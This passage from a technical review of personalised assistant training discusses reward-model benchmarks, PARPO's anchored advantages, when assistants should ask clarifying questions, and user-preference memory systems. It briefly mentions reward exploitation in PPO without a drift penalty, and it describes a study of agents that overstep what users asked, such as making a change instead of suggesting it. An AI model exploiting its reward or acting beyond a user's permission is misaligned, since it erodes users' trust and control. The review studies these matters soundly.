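| Skywork-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model led to the best answers in both experiments, but the least accurate one came a close second. Training with two models that were about 66% accurate made the policy worse than before training. The PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the original model, which makes it easier to exploit a reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and final score was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for PPO.

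Ma, Gao and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. Their correlations are higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, correlations this low could easily arise by chance. They reply that each accuracy figure is based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the accuracy figures precise, but the correlations are still calculated from six models.

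Other tests are no more encouraging. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) examines reward models that steer an answer as it is being written, and concludes that their accuracy is a very poor guide to choosing between them. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had reward models choose among 64 candidate texts and measured how much wording the chosen text shared with what the user had actually written. Four general reward models achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement over a random pick, and none on three of the nine datasets.

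Ma, Zhang and Zhao also compared six personalised methods on three datasets of reviews, giving each method labelled comparisons from up to eight of the user's past reviews. LoRe came fifth once and fourth twice. Another method, VPL, did better than LoRe on all three datasets, although LoRe had beaten it in all of Bose and colleagues' tests. Shared wording is a narrow measure of what people like, and Ma, Zhang and Zhao ran LoRe on a different base model. Still, a developer couldn't safely choose between these methods based on their accuracy on one dataset.

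*P-GenRM* (2026) trains policies on a personalised reward, using both GRPO and DPO. Three language models then rate how well the answers suit each user. Such ratings need checking against people's, because *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) finds that strong model judges and purpose-built reward models both correlate at only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalised answers. Trained annotators also agreed only moderately with each other, as expected if they were guessing what someone else would like.

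### Two advantages and a running anchor

When users score drafts instead of choosing between two, they may use the scale differently, so one person's 3 out of 10 may be another's 8. Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem gave the benefit of a user-aware policy, designed a training method for this problem called Personalized Anchor Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization (PARPO). PARPO trains an agent that uses tools such as a calendar, and gives each attempt one reward for general task quality and another for personal fit.

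The advantage for task quality is the ordinary GRPO advantage, computed from the task rewards alone. For personal fit, PARPO also keeps an anchor for each user $u$, which consists of a running average $m_u$ of past personal rewards $R^{\text{pers}}$ and a running variance $v_u$. After each batch, it moves both part of the way towards the new values:

$$m_u \leftarrow \rho\, m_u + (1-\rho)\operatorname{mean}(R^{\text{pers}}), \qquad v_u \leftarrow \rho\, v_u + (1-\rho)\operatorname{var}(R^{\text{pers}})$$

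A $\rho$ close to 1 makes the anchor change slowly. For attempt $i$ in a group, the personal baseline and advantage are then

$$b_u = \max\!\big(\operatorname{mean}(R^{\text{pers}}),\; m_u - \gamma\sqrt{v_u}\big), \qquad A_i^{\text{pers}} = \frac{R_i^{\text{pers}} - b_u}{\sqrt{v_u}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets a margin. (Both advantages also have a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Training uses a weighted sum of the two advantages.

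### A generous scorer and a harsh one

Suppose the assistant makes four attempts at a request for each of two users, one generous and one harsh. The generous user's personal rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the harsh user's are 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. If a developer put all eight attempts in one group, the mean reward would be 0.55 and the standard deviation 0.30. The generous user's two worse attempts would each get an advantage of +0.82, and the harsh user's two better attempts would each get −0.82. Training would reinforce the attempts that the generous user liked less and discourage those that the harsh user liked more.

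If the two users' anchors are 0.85 and 0.25 and each user's standard deviation is 0.05, PARPO gives both users' better attempts an advantage of +1 and their worse ones −1. But ordinary GRPO gives the same advantages if each user's four attempts form their own group.

Zhang and colleagues' case against GRPO assumes that it pools users. Let $V_u$ and $\sigma_u$ be the mean and standard deviation of rewards for one user's request, and $V_{\text{pool}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{pool}}$ the same quantities across all users. They prove that the error in GRPO's advantage for an attempt with reward $R$ is at most

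$$\frac{|V_u - V_{\text{pool}}|}{\sigma_{\min}} + \frac{|R - V_u|\,|\sigma_u - \sigma_{\text{pool}}|}{\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the standard deviations, and the tiny constant is left out. If every group belongs to one user, the pooled quantities equal the user's own and both terms are zero.

That seems to be the case in the paper's own experiments. For ETAPP-Hard, one of its tests, each of 200 instructions became 16 training examples, one for each fictional user, with that user's profile in the prompt. GRPO compares repeated attempts at the same prompt, so it wouldn't mix users. The only error left in the baseline is the sampling error from averaging a few attempts.

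Differences in scale can still matter within one user's group if the developer adds the task and personal-fit rewards before computing the advantage. Suppose two of the harsh user's attempts complete the task (task reward 1) and two fail (task reward 0), with one attempt in each pair earning 0.3 for personal fit and the other 0.2. The sums are 1.3, 1.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The two successful attempts get advantages of +1.09 and +0.90, so training barely favours the one the user preferred. A user who scored from 0 to 1 would have far more influence. Computing an advantage for each reward separately and averaging the two gives +1, 0, 0 and −1, whatever range the user scores in. This is a good reason to separate the rewards, but separating them doesn't require an anchor.

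An anchor would be more useful for an assistant already in use, where each user reacts to only one attempt and there is no group to average. With an anchor, a score of 0.3 from the harsh user would count as better than usual, and 0.8 from the generous user as worse. PARPO's formula would need changing to handle single attempts, because the mean of one score is the score itself, so the advantage could never be positive.

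### The baseline has a floor

Zhang and colleagues write that their baseline can't drift too far above the user's historical average, but their formula only limits how far below that average it can fall. The baseline is the larger of the group's mean and $m_u - \gamma\sqrt{v_u}$, so it can rise as high as the group's mean does. An upper limit would need the smaller of the group's mean and something like $m_u + \gamma\sqrt{v_u}$. The maximum appears in both the main text and the appendix, so the mistake is probably in the description.

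With $\gamma = 1$, the harsh user's floor is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20. Suppose four attempts go badly and earn 0.10, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.16. GRPO would use their mean of 0.12 as the baseline and give the last attempt an advantage of +1.63. PARPO uses the floor of 0.20 as the baseline and gives the four attempts −2, −2, −1.6 and −0.8, so training makes even the best of them less likely. If all four had earned 0.10, GRPO's advantages would all be zero and provide no training signal, while PARPO would make all four attempts less likely. In a good group with rewards of 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the floor has no effect and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1.

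The floor may well be useful, because it stops the policy from learning to repeat the least bad of several poor attempts. But the same anchor applies to all of a user's requests, easy and hard. If a request is unusually difficult, four sensible attempts could all score below the floor, and training would discourage all of them.

The anchor also changes the denominator of the advantage. If the harsh user's four rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.26, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of those four rewards, which turns trivial differences into advantages of −1 and +1. PARPO divides by the user's long-run standard deviation of 0.05 instead, which gives −0.1 and +0.1.

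### Results on ETAPP and SJAgent

ETAPP is a public test of personal assistants. Its 16 fictional users make requests about email, schedules, shopping, health and other everyday matters. A model judge gives each attempt three scores from 0 to 5, for procedure, personal fit and proactive help, and their sum is divided by 15 to give a total of at most 1. Zhang and colleagues made a harder version, ETAPP-Hard. In SJAgent, the agent advises merchants on 1688, a Chinese wholesale platform, and a model judge rates its reports on five qualities, also with a maximum total of 1. The table gives the totals for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. SkillRL is an existing method that stores reusable skills from successful attempts.

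| Test | GRPO | SkillRL | Zhang and colleagues' full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETAPP | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.833 |
| ETAPP-Hard | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.798 |
| SJAgent | 0.725 | 0.793 | 0.827 |

The full system scored highest on all three tests, but besides PARPO it includes a memory of skills and a reward model trained on users' profiles and past choices. On ETAPP with a 4-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 0.771, compared with 0.701 without the memory and 0.723 with GRPO in place of PARPO.

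Separating the two rewards without an anchor scored 0.725, hardly better than GRPO, so nearly all of PARPO's gain came from the anchor. The pooling argument can't explain the anchor's effect if each group already belonged to one user. The floor and the steadier denominator are more likely reasons, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test them separately.

Some of the other comparisons are harder to explain. The personal reward model has one half for a user's own interests and another for their tendency to follow what is popular. Removing either half lowered the score to about 0.72, yet removing the whole model lowered it only to 0.760. Perhaps the scores vary by several points from run to run. The two halves may also be less distinct than intended. Their training formulas are meant to give more weight to unpopular items in one half and popular items in the other, but as printed, they only add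 the weight as a constant, which doesn't affect what the model learns.

The evidence for better personalisation is stronger on ETAPP than on SJAgent. Fifteen human experts compared answers to 20 ETAPP tasks without knowing which system had written them, and rated the full system highest, especially for relevance to the user. On SJAgent, the full system scored 3.14 out of 4 for matching the merchant's profile, barely above the 3.11 of the best other trained model. GPT-4o scored 3.89 without any further training. The full system's largest lead over SkillRL on SJAgent was in backing up claims with real data.

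The same 16 fictional users appear in both the training and test data of ETAPP-Hard. Almost all the instructions also appear in both, because Zhang and colleagues split the examples at random. The test therefore doesn't measure how well the agent would serve a new user. For a new user, the anchor would help little at first, because PARPO sets it to the average of the user's first batch of rewards, which is close to the baseline GRPO would use.

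## Training an assistant when to ask

An assistant that has little evidence of what a user wants can ask. A question can reveal preferences that no old email or calendar entry records, but it also interrupts the user. In the 1990s, researchers were already working out when an interruption is worthwhile.

### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that ran on top of the Outlook email and calendar software. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something in response. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to check.

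Horvitz's rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let $p$ be the probability that the user has the goal $G$, and $u(X,G)$ and $u(X,\bar G)$ the value of option $X$ when the user does and doesn't have it. Then

$$EU(X) = p\,u(X,G) + (1-p)\,u(X,\bar G)$$

For each option this is a straight line in $p$, and the best option changes where the lines cross. Write $N$ for doing nothing, $D$ for asking (Horvitz calls it dialog) and $A$ for acting. Setting $EU(D)=EU(N)$ gives the probability above which asking beats doing nothing, and setting $EU(A)=EU(D)$ gives the probability above which acting beats asking:

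$$p_{\text{ask}} = \frac{u(N,\bar G)-u(D,\bar G)}{u(N,\bar G)-u(D,\bar G)+u(D,G)-u(N,G)}$$

$$p_{\text{act}} = \frac{u(D,\bar G)-u(A,\bar G)}{u(D,\bar G)-u(A,\bar G)+u(A,G)-u(D,G)}$$

Suppose an assistant must decide whether to send an email reply it has drafted. Interrupting the user takes 1 minute of their time, and correcting a wrong email takes 30 minutes. If the user wanted a reply and the assistant does nothing, the user spends 5 minutes on it.

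| Option | Cost if the user wants the reply sent | Cost if not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 minutes | 0 |
| Ask | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Send | 0 | 30 minutes |

Treating costs as negative utilities gives $p_{\text{ask}} = 1/5$ and $p_{\text{act}} = 29/30$. The assistant should do nothing below 20%, ask between 20% and about 97%, and send the reply only above that. If the user is concentrating on something else and loses 4 minutes to an interruption, the range for asking shrinks to between 80% and 87%. Above about 4.3 minutes, asking is never the best option.

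The harm from sending a wrong email matters just as much. If a wrong email to an important client would lose the user 300 minutes, the assistant would need to be 99.7% sure before sending an email without asking. LookOut could act with less certainty because it left the appointment on the screen for the user to correct.

LookOut's users could set the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, had earlier built agents that learned to schedule meetings and handle email by watching the user. Their users set a "tell-me" threshold, above which the agent made a suggestion, and a higher "do-it" threshold, above which it acted. Thresholds are easier to set than utilities, but users may not realise what their thresholds imply about how bad a mistake is. If an interruption takes up one minute, a do-it threshold of 90% implies that a wrong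 email is as bad as losing ten minutes.

LookOut had only one goal to estimate and one thing to ask about. A language model also has to choose the question. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question $a$, given the conversation so far $h$, as the improvement it brings to the best expected outcome:

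$$V(a\mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U_u(y)\mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U_u(y)\mid h]$$

Here $o$ is the user's answer, $y$ is what the assistant produces, and $U_u$ is how much user $u$ values it. In the example above, if the assistant is 90% sure, its best option without asking is to send the reply, with an expected loss of 3 minutes. An answer would remove that loss, so the question is worth 3 minutes, and asking it takes 1 minute. An assistant can't do this calculation for every question it might ask, but training can teach it to make roughly the same judgement.

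### Vague requests and users with preferences

*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces an environment called UserVille and a training method called PPP, which stands for productivity, proactivity and personalisation. The tasks were software engineering and research, not office work. In the software task, the agent reads a bug report and lists the functions in a program that need changing. In the research task, it answers a difficult question by searching a collection of documents.

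The original requests contain everything the agent needs, so UserVille uses a language model to make them vague, keeping at most one key detail. This cuts the average software request from 194 words to 11 and the average research request from 97 to 18. One research question describes an author's career, a co-written article and its funding, and asks which company in Nepal employed the author as a biotechnologist. The vague version is "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?"

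GPT-5-Nano plays the user. It sees the precise request and uses it to answer the agent's questions. Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about questions. Twelve of these appear in training, such as wanting no questions, wanting at least three, answering only at the beginning, or answering only multiple-choice questions.

The simulated user also rates how much effort each question takes. A question is low-effort if the precise request already answers it, medium-effort if the user can't or won't answer it, and high-effort if the user has to find something out, for example by reading the program's code.

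### What PPP rewards

The reward is the sum of three parts:

| Part | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Productivity | The score for the task itself |
| Proactivity | +0.05 if every question is low-effort; −0.1 for each medium-effort question and −0.5 for each high-effort one |
| Personalisation | +0.05 for following the user's preference; otherwise a penalty that depends on the preference |

A question without options costs 0.5 if the user answers only multiple-choice questions. Asking anything costs 1 if the user wants no questions.

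Suppose the user answers only multiple-choice questions, and three attempts all complete the task. The first asks one easy question with options and earns 1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.10. The second also offers options, but the user has to search the code to choose between them, so the attempt earns 1 − 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The third asks an open question, the user replies "I don't know", and the attempt earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.40. An attempt that guesses wrong without asking earns at most the two 0.05 bonuses.

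With these numbers, a high-effort question is worth asking only if it raises the expected task score by more than 0.5. Low-effort questions carry no penalty, however many the agent asks, unless the user's preference limits them. That may be reasonable for a programmer waiting for a bug fix, but six easy questions about every email would be too many.

The training formula also counts any total below 0 as 0 and any total above 1 as 1. Pestering the user therefore barely lowers the score of an attempt that fails the task completely.

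Sun and colleagues started from Seed-OSS-36B, an open model with 36 billion parameters, and trained it for 200 steps with a version of GRPO in which the model made eight attempts at each task. Each request appeared 13 times, once in its precise form and 12 times in its vague form, once for each training preference. In preliminary runs without the effort bonus and penalties, the agent asked 4.65 questions on average, and 51% of them were good. With both, it asked 1.10 questions on average, and 93% were good.

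### Where the 21.6 points come from

In testing, the proactivity score is the percentage of sessions that needed low effort from the user. A silent wrong guess counts as high effort because the user has to find and fix the mistake. The personalisation score is the percentage of sessions in which the agent followed the user's preference, counting only sessions in which it asked a question. The last column averages all three scores over both tasks.

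| Model | Software: task score | Software: proactivity | Software: personalisation | Average, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 40.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B, before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 45.3 |
| PPP | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 62.0 |
| PPP without the proactivity reward | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 55.1 |
| PPP without the personalisation reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 53.2 |
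| Task score only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 45.0 |

PPP's average is 21.6 points above GPT-5's and 16.7 above its starting model's. Nearly 90% of the lead over GPT-5 comes from proactivity and personalisation on the software task, where the two models' task scores were almost equal. PPP was trained for these two qualities, as scored by the same kind of simulated user, and GPT-5 was not.

Removing either the proactivity or the personalisation reward made the agent much worse at what that reward measures. Training on the task score alone left the average score slightly below where it started, so an agent can get better at its tasks while becoming more annoying to work with. Adding the other two rewards barely changed the task score. PPP scored half a point lower on software and about one point higher on research than training on the task score alone.

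Training with PPP also made the agent better at following eight preferences that Sun and colleagues had kept out of training. Without the personalisation reward, its success at one of these, wrapping questions in JSON, fell from nearly 100% to about 30%. However, all eight concern the form or content of a question, such as asking it in Italian, avoiding commas or including a joke, so they don't test whether the agent can adapt to a new preference about when or how often to ask. The agent also seems to have known each user's preference from the start, since the reward refers to a "stated preference". The result is therefore evidence that the agent follows instructions about questions, but not that it can work out how much questioning a person will tolerate.

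Sun and colleagues then had 33 people with programming experience try the agents on real bugs. The participants gave PPP an overall rating of 3.75, clearly above the untrained model's 3.45. GPT-5 got 3.79, so PPP's large lead over it disappeared when real people did the rating. They found the number of questions about right in 79% of cases, but PPP asked them more high-effort questions than the other agents did, so the simulated user's measure of effort didn't match theirs very well.

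### From code to calendars

To apply this skill to an inbox, the agent would have to recognise what information is missing. This is fairly easy in UserVille, because an 11-word bug report is almost certainly incomplete. A request like "Reply to Sam" is even shorter, but earlier messages may contain everything the agent needs. The agent would have to learn to check those messages before asking, and UserVille's users have no message history.

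Asking also helps only if the user knows the answer. UserVille's users can look it up in a precise request, but someone deciding whether to skip a conference may not have made up their mind. UserVille's users also reply at once, while a person in a meeting may take three hours, and the free slot could be gone by then. A wrong guess in UserVille only fails the task, but an email assistant could send something the user didn't want, so its reward would need a separate and much larger penalty for that.

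*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) tests part of this with a purchasing task. The agent must choose the cheapest supplier, out of four, that can deliver in time, but the person delegating the task hasn't given the deadline. The agent can search a packet of documents for it or ask. Delay, searching, interrupting and answering each carry a separate penalty.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 516 tasks in nine simulated everyday apps, including email and notes. In one task, the user wants to attach a workout note to an email but has two. In another, the address the user gave doesn't exist. The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, completed 48.6% of the tasks. An agent using GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%, but 78.1% when it had all the user's answers in advance. Much of the difficulty was therefore in asking for them.

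AppWorld-UL doesn't train agents, but it provides much of what training would need, because a program can check the final state of the apps and whether the agent asked every question it needed to. A developer would still have to add a penalty for questions. By design, the score doesn't penalise unnecessary ones, so an agent trained on it could learn to ask about everything.

The simulated user also has to be reliable. In AppWorld-UL, the simulated user works from a list of questions and answers, and tells the agent to decide for itself about anything else. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues found only 4 wrong replies among 312. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), where agents use websites and other software for simulated people, 78% of the users' answers added details that weren't in the task, and 9% contradicted it. In one case the agent asked which year the user meant, and every simulated user named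 a year the site had no data for. The agent failed, although the original request succeeded when the agent didn't ask. An agent trained with such users could learn that asking is harmful.

### What an interruption costs

An assistant that asks too little makes guesses that the user may not discover until an email has been sent. But if it asks too much, the user might as well do the work, since answering a one-minute question about each of 60 emails would take an hour. *iPrefBench* (2026) finds that prompting agents to ask more on phone tasks raised their success rate but also the share of unnecessary questions.

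The right balance between asking and not asking depends on the user, so a single fixed penalty for interruptions would be wrong for some users. In the earlier example, suppose the assistant is 50% sure that the user wants the reply sent. Doing nothing would lose the user 2.5 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask a user who loses 1 minute to an interruption but not one who loses 4.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, make the price part of the model's input. Their reward for answering an ambiguous question is

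$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\, n_{\text{questions}} - \beta\, n_{\text{words}}$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, $n_{\text{questions}}$ is the number of clarifying questions and $n_{\text{words}}$ is the length of the final answer. The model sees $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before it responds. Asking pays if it should raise accuracy by more than $\alpha$. The model could also answer several interpretations at once, which avoids a question but makes the answer longer.

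During training, the model generated many conversations for each question and each pair of penalties. Berant and colleagues worked out which sequence of actions did best on average across the question's possible meanings, then trained the model on good examples of that sequence, so that it wouldn't learn to guess because one guess was lucky. After training, the model asked a clarifying question 55% of the time when there was no penalty for asking and 18% when the penalty was 20 points. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen before. Without such training, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often as the penalty rose.

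These were factual questions and questions about financial documents, and Berant and colleagues leave open how an assistant would learn how much a real user minds being asked. Pranav M R and colleagues avoid setting a penalty for each question. They trained a small model with simulated users who could run out of patience at a point hidden from the model, and rewarded it for the share of missing details it recovered. This encouraged it to ask the most useful questions early. In 456 sessions, 76 real people tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator, and the trained model got closer to the picture with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that the skill can transfer from simulated users to people, although mistakes do less harm in this task than in one like writing an email.

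The burden that questions place on a user depends on more than their number. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives every question a penalty of 1 point, plus up to 1 more if it is hard to read and up to 1 more if the agent could have found the answer itself or didn't need it. Two annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher penalty more tiring 75% of the time. Needless questions accounted for most of this effect.

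They also limited agents to between one and three questions in simulated customer service and shopping. The agents kept only 49% to 80% of the gain in task score that came from asking questions. They kept 86% to 94% of their total score, but they could have earned much of that without asking anything. With a limit of three, agents lost about 2 points of task score (out of 100) for each unit of user attention the limit saved. That limit is better only for users who value a unit of their attention more highly than those 2 points.

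Besides causing mistakes, acting without asking can reduce users' trust. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people scenarios in which an agent went further than the user wanted, for example by making a change instead of suggesting it. Trust fell sharply after a single overstep, even when the result was correct, and didn't always recover when the agent returned to doing what the user wanted. In Horvitz's terms, this loss of trust lowers the utility of sending even the right email without permission, which raises the probability at which an assistant should stop asking. A reward based only on whether the email was right would not account for the lost trust.

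## Where an assistant keeps what it learns about its user

An assistant should store a user's answer to a question so that it doesn't have to ask again. It can write a note, as PEARL did in its Strategy Hub. A developer can also build the answer into the software that chooses what the model reads, or train it into the model's weights. Three systems from 2026 each use one of these methods. A user who wants no meetings before ten, except with their manager, is a useful example for comparing them, because the rule has an exception and may well change.

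### Notes that the assistant asks for and corrects

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) presents PAHF, an agent that keeps short written notes about each user. Before acting, it searches the notes, and if they don't make clear what to do, it asks the user. If it then does the wrong thing, the user can correct it, and the agent updates its notes.

Suppose the user asks for a call with a supplier. PAHF has no notes yet, so it asks which times suit, and the user answers "nothing before ten". PAHF stores this and books the call. A week later the manager proposes nine o'clock. PAHF finds its note, so it doesn't ask the user and offers half past ten instead. The user objects that nine is fine for the manager.

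A language model first checks whether this feedback contains anything personal, which a plain "thank you" would not. It then condenses the feedback into a note and finds the most similar note already stored. If the two are similar enough, the model merges them, ideally into "no meetings before ten, except with the manager". Otherwise it stores the new note separately.

The merge is a weak point because the model could generalise from a single event. If the user takes one call at nine because a client is in Tokyo, the model could record a permanent exception for clients. *HabitusMem* (2026) uses a more structured record, with separate fields for the preference, the evidence for it, when it applies, and whether it is active or the user has retracted it. Such fields would at least let the model record that the exception applied only once.

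### Two kinds of error

An assistant can make a mistake because it doesn't know what the user wants, or because it is confident of something that is no longer true. The second kind comes from preference drift, a change over time in what a user wants. Liang and colleagues prove that questions and corrections together keep both kinds of error low. Suppose a user makes $T$ requests and changes preferences at most $K$ times, and a share $\gamma$ of the requests is ambiguous. If the assistant asks up to $k$ questions about each ambiguous request, each with $m$ possible answers, the expected number of mistakes is at most of the order of

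$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}$$

For example, suppose a user makes 200 requests, 40 of them ambiguous, and changes preference twice. If the assistant asks one four-way question per ambiguous request, the expected number of mistakes is at most 2 + 40/4 = 12. A second question per ambiguous request would reduce this limit to 4.5.

An assistant that never asks questions makes mistakes in proportion to the number of ambiguous requests. One that asks only when it is unsure still needs corrections to learn that a preference has changed. If the change comes at a random point in 200 requests, the proof gives an average of at least 50 mistakes without corrections, while an assistant that receives corrections makes only one.

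The proof assumes that users answer truthfully, that every question is as informative as possible, and that users correct every mistake in a way that reveals the right action. If a user corrects only one mistake in three, a change leads to an average of three mistakes instead of one. The case for corrections also assumes that the assistant never checks a belief it is sure of. If it asked every 20 requests whether the ten o'clock rule still held, it would make fewer than 20 mistakes per change without any corrections, but it would ask ten questions over 200 requests.

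### What happened when preferences changed

Liang and colleagues tested PAHF on household and shopping tasks. In the household tasks, a simulated robot fetches objects or puts them away for 40 users, choosing from written options. In the shopping tasks, the agent picks one of three products, or none, for 20 users. A product is right only if all its listed features suit the user.

The agent first learns from feedback, then takes a test without it. The users' preferences then change, and the agent repeats the learning tasks before a second test. GPT-4o served as the agent and simulated the users, except that a fixed program judged the purchases. The table gives the share of test tasks each agent got right.

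| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Memory, questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Memory, corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF, with both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

On the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions ended up worse than the one with no memory. Its old notes made every request look clear, so it stopped asking. This didn't happen on the shopping tasks, where the same agent improved by more than 20 points. The reason for the difference is unclear, but repeating the same shopping tasks may have helped.

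PAHF scores between 0.5 and 3.4 points higher than corrections alone. Asking questions mostly spared users mistakes early in learning, which the test scores don't measure. GPT-4o is also an old model, and with GPT-4.1 as the agent, PAHF reached 82% and 79% on the household tasks.

The changes were unusually easy to notice. Household preferences flipped to their opposites, and in Liang and colleagues' examples the simulated users say they used to prefer tea and now prefer coffee. A real user who moves closer to the office might start accepting meetings at half past nine without saying so. PAHF learns from answers and corrections, so its note about ten o'clock could remain for months.

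### Code written for one user

A harness is the software around a model that selects what the model reads and adds instructions. Most assistants use the same harness for everyone. In *HYPERHARNESS* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model instead writes part of the harness for each user, based on that user's history.

For the ten o'clock rule, this code might recognise a request about a meeting, search the history for entries about mornings and the manager, and add an instruction to offer times from ten onwards. One of the paper's programs similarly adds a statement to the prompt that the user has objected to rigid meeting times, but only when the request concerns time management and the retrieved records contain phrases such as "fixed meeting times".

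GPT-6 Sol writes the code, following a set of prompts, helper programs and settings that Tan and colleagues call the generator. Training improves the generator and leaves all model weights unchanged. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator produces code for a group of training users.
2. A separate answering model uses each user's code to attempt benchmark tasks for that user, and the benchmark scores the answers.
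3. GPT-6 Sol examines the code, the scores and logs of what happened, and revises the generator.
4. The revised generator produces new code for the same users. It normally replaces the old generator if the average score is higher.

The quantity that training tries to raise is

$$J(S) = \operatorname{mean}_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{h\sim G_S(H_u)}\big[m_u(h)\big]$$

where $G_S$ is the generator with its current prompts and code $S$, $H_u$ is the history of training user $u$, $h$ is the code written from it, and $m_u(h)$ is the score that the code earns. Nobody has to decide what the ideal code looks like. After at most ten rounds, the generator stays fixed and writes code for new users in one pass, without any scored tasks of their own.

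This method reuses a reward, since it still needs scored tasks for 25 to 100 training users. For it to work for other people, habits such as separating lasting tastes from passing interests must be useful for them too.

Tan and colleagues tested three answering models on three benchmarks. PersonaMemv3 covers assistant tasks such as recommendations. Mem-PAL tests whether a model can give the solution a user would prefer, and MemoryCD tests whether it can predict people's product rankings, ratings and reviews. The table shows HyperHarness's lead in points over the best competing method that used the history.

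| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaMemv3 | +5.95 | −0.31 | +0.80 |
| Mem-PAL | +3.39 | −0.04 | +0.35 |
| MemoryCD | +0.29 | +0.87 | +0.25 |

Only two of the leads are large, both with the smallest model. The others are below one point, and some may be due to chance because the generated code differs each time. A model judge also assigns part of the PersonaMemv3 score.

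The small model's largest gain on PersonaMemv3 was on tasks where using personal information would be inappropriate. HyperHarness scored 77.7 on these tasks, compared with 66.9 for the best competing method that used the history and 69.5 for the model without any history. Similarly, an assistant with the ten o'clock rule in its prompt should not use it when the user asks for help with a train timetable.

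The clearer benefit is efficiency. On MemoryCD, the small model scored about the same with HyperHarness as with a prompt containing as much history as would fit, but it read and wrote about 3,100 tokens per request instead of 32,500. These counts exclude training the generator. Tan and colleagues estimate that HyperHarness becomes more efficient than optimising a prompt or harness separately for each person after roughly 9 to 35 users.

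### A few styles stored in weights

An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the base model stays fixed. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) train one adapter for each of a few styles and choose between them at every request. Their method, PLF, has four styles for single requests (warm, impersonal, concise and thorough) and two for tutoring (explaining directly and guiding with questions). The first four come from preferences that recurred among participants in PRISM, the chatbot dataset used to test LoRe.

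PLF cannot store the ten o'clock rule, because its adapters store ways of writing that many users share. It could make the refusal of a nine o'clock meeting brief or friendly, but the model would have to receive the rule with the request, for example from a note.

Suppose PLF is training the concise adapter on a request to decline an early meeting. The adapter drafts a reply that begins "Thank you so much". A larger model, the critic, compares the draft with a description of the concise style and advises dropping the thanks. The unmodified base model then acts as a teacher. Its prompt contains the request, the style description and the critic's advice, but it doesn't write a new reply. At each point in the adapter's draft, it calculates how likely every possible next token would be, given that advice. Training moves the adapter's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

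$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}_{i,t}\,\|\,p^{\text{adapter}}_{i,t}\big)$$

Here $i$ runs over drafts, $t$ over positions in a draft, and $N$ is the total number of tokens. The gap between the two sets of probabilities is $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\ln\big(p(v)/q(v)\big)$, summed over possible tokens $v$. If the teacher gives "No" a 90% chance and "Thank" 10% as the first word, and the adapter gives each 50%, the gap is 0.37. The gap is zero when the probabilities match. The adapter's input leaves out the style description and the advice, so it has to learn to write concisely without them.

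The gate $g_i$ is 0 if the critic suggests no changes and 1 otherwise, which keeps training from altering replies that are already good. A model judge preferred the version trained with the gate in 61% of comparisons on single requests, counting ties as half. This result comes from one training run of each version. In tutoring there is no critic, and the feedback is a simulated student's next message.

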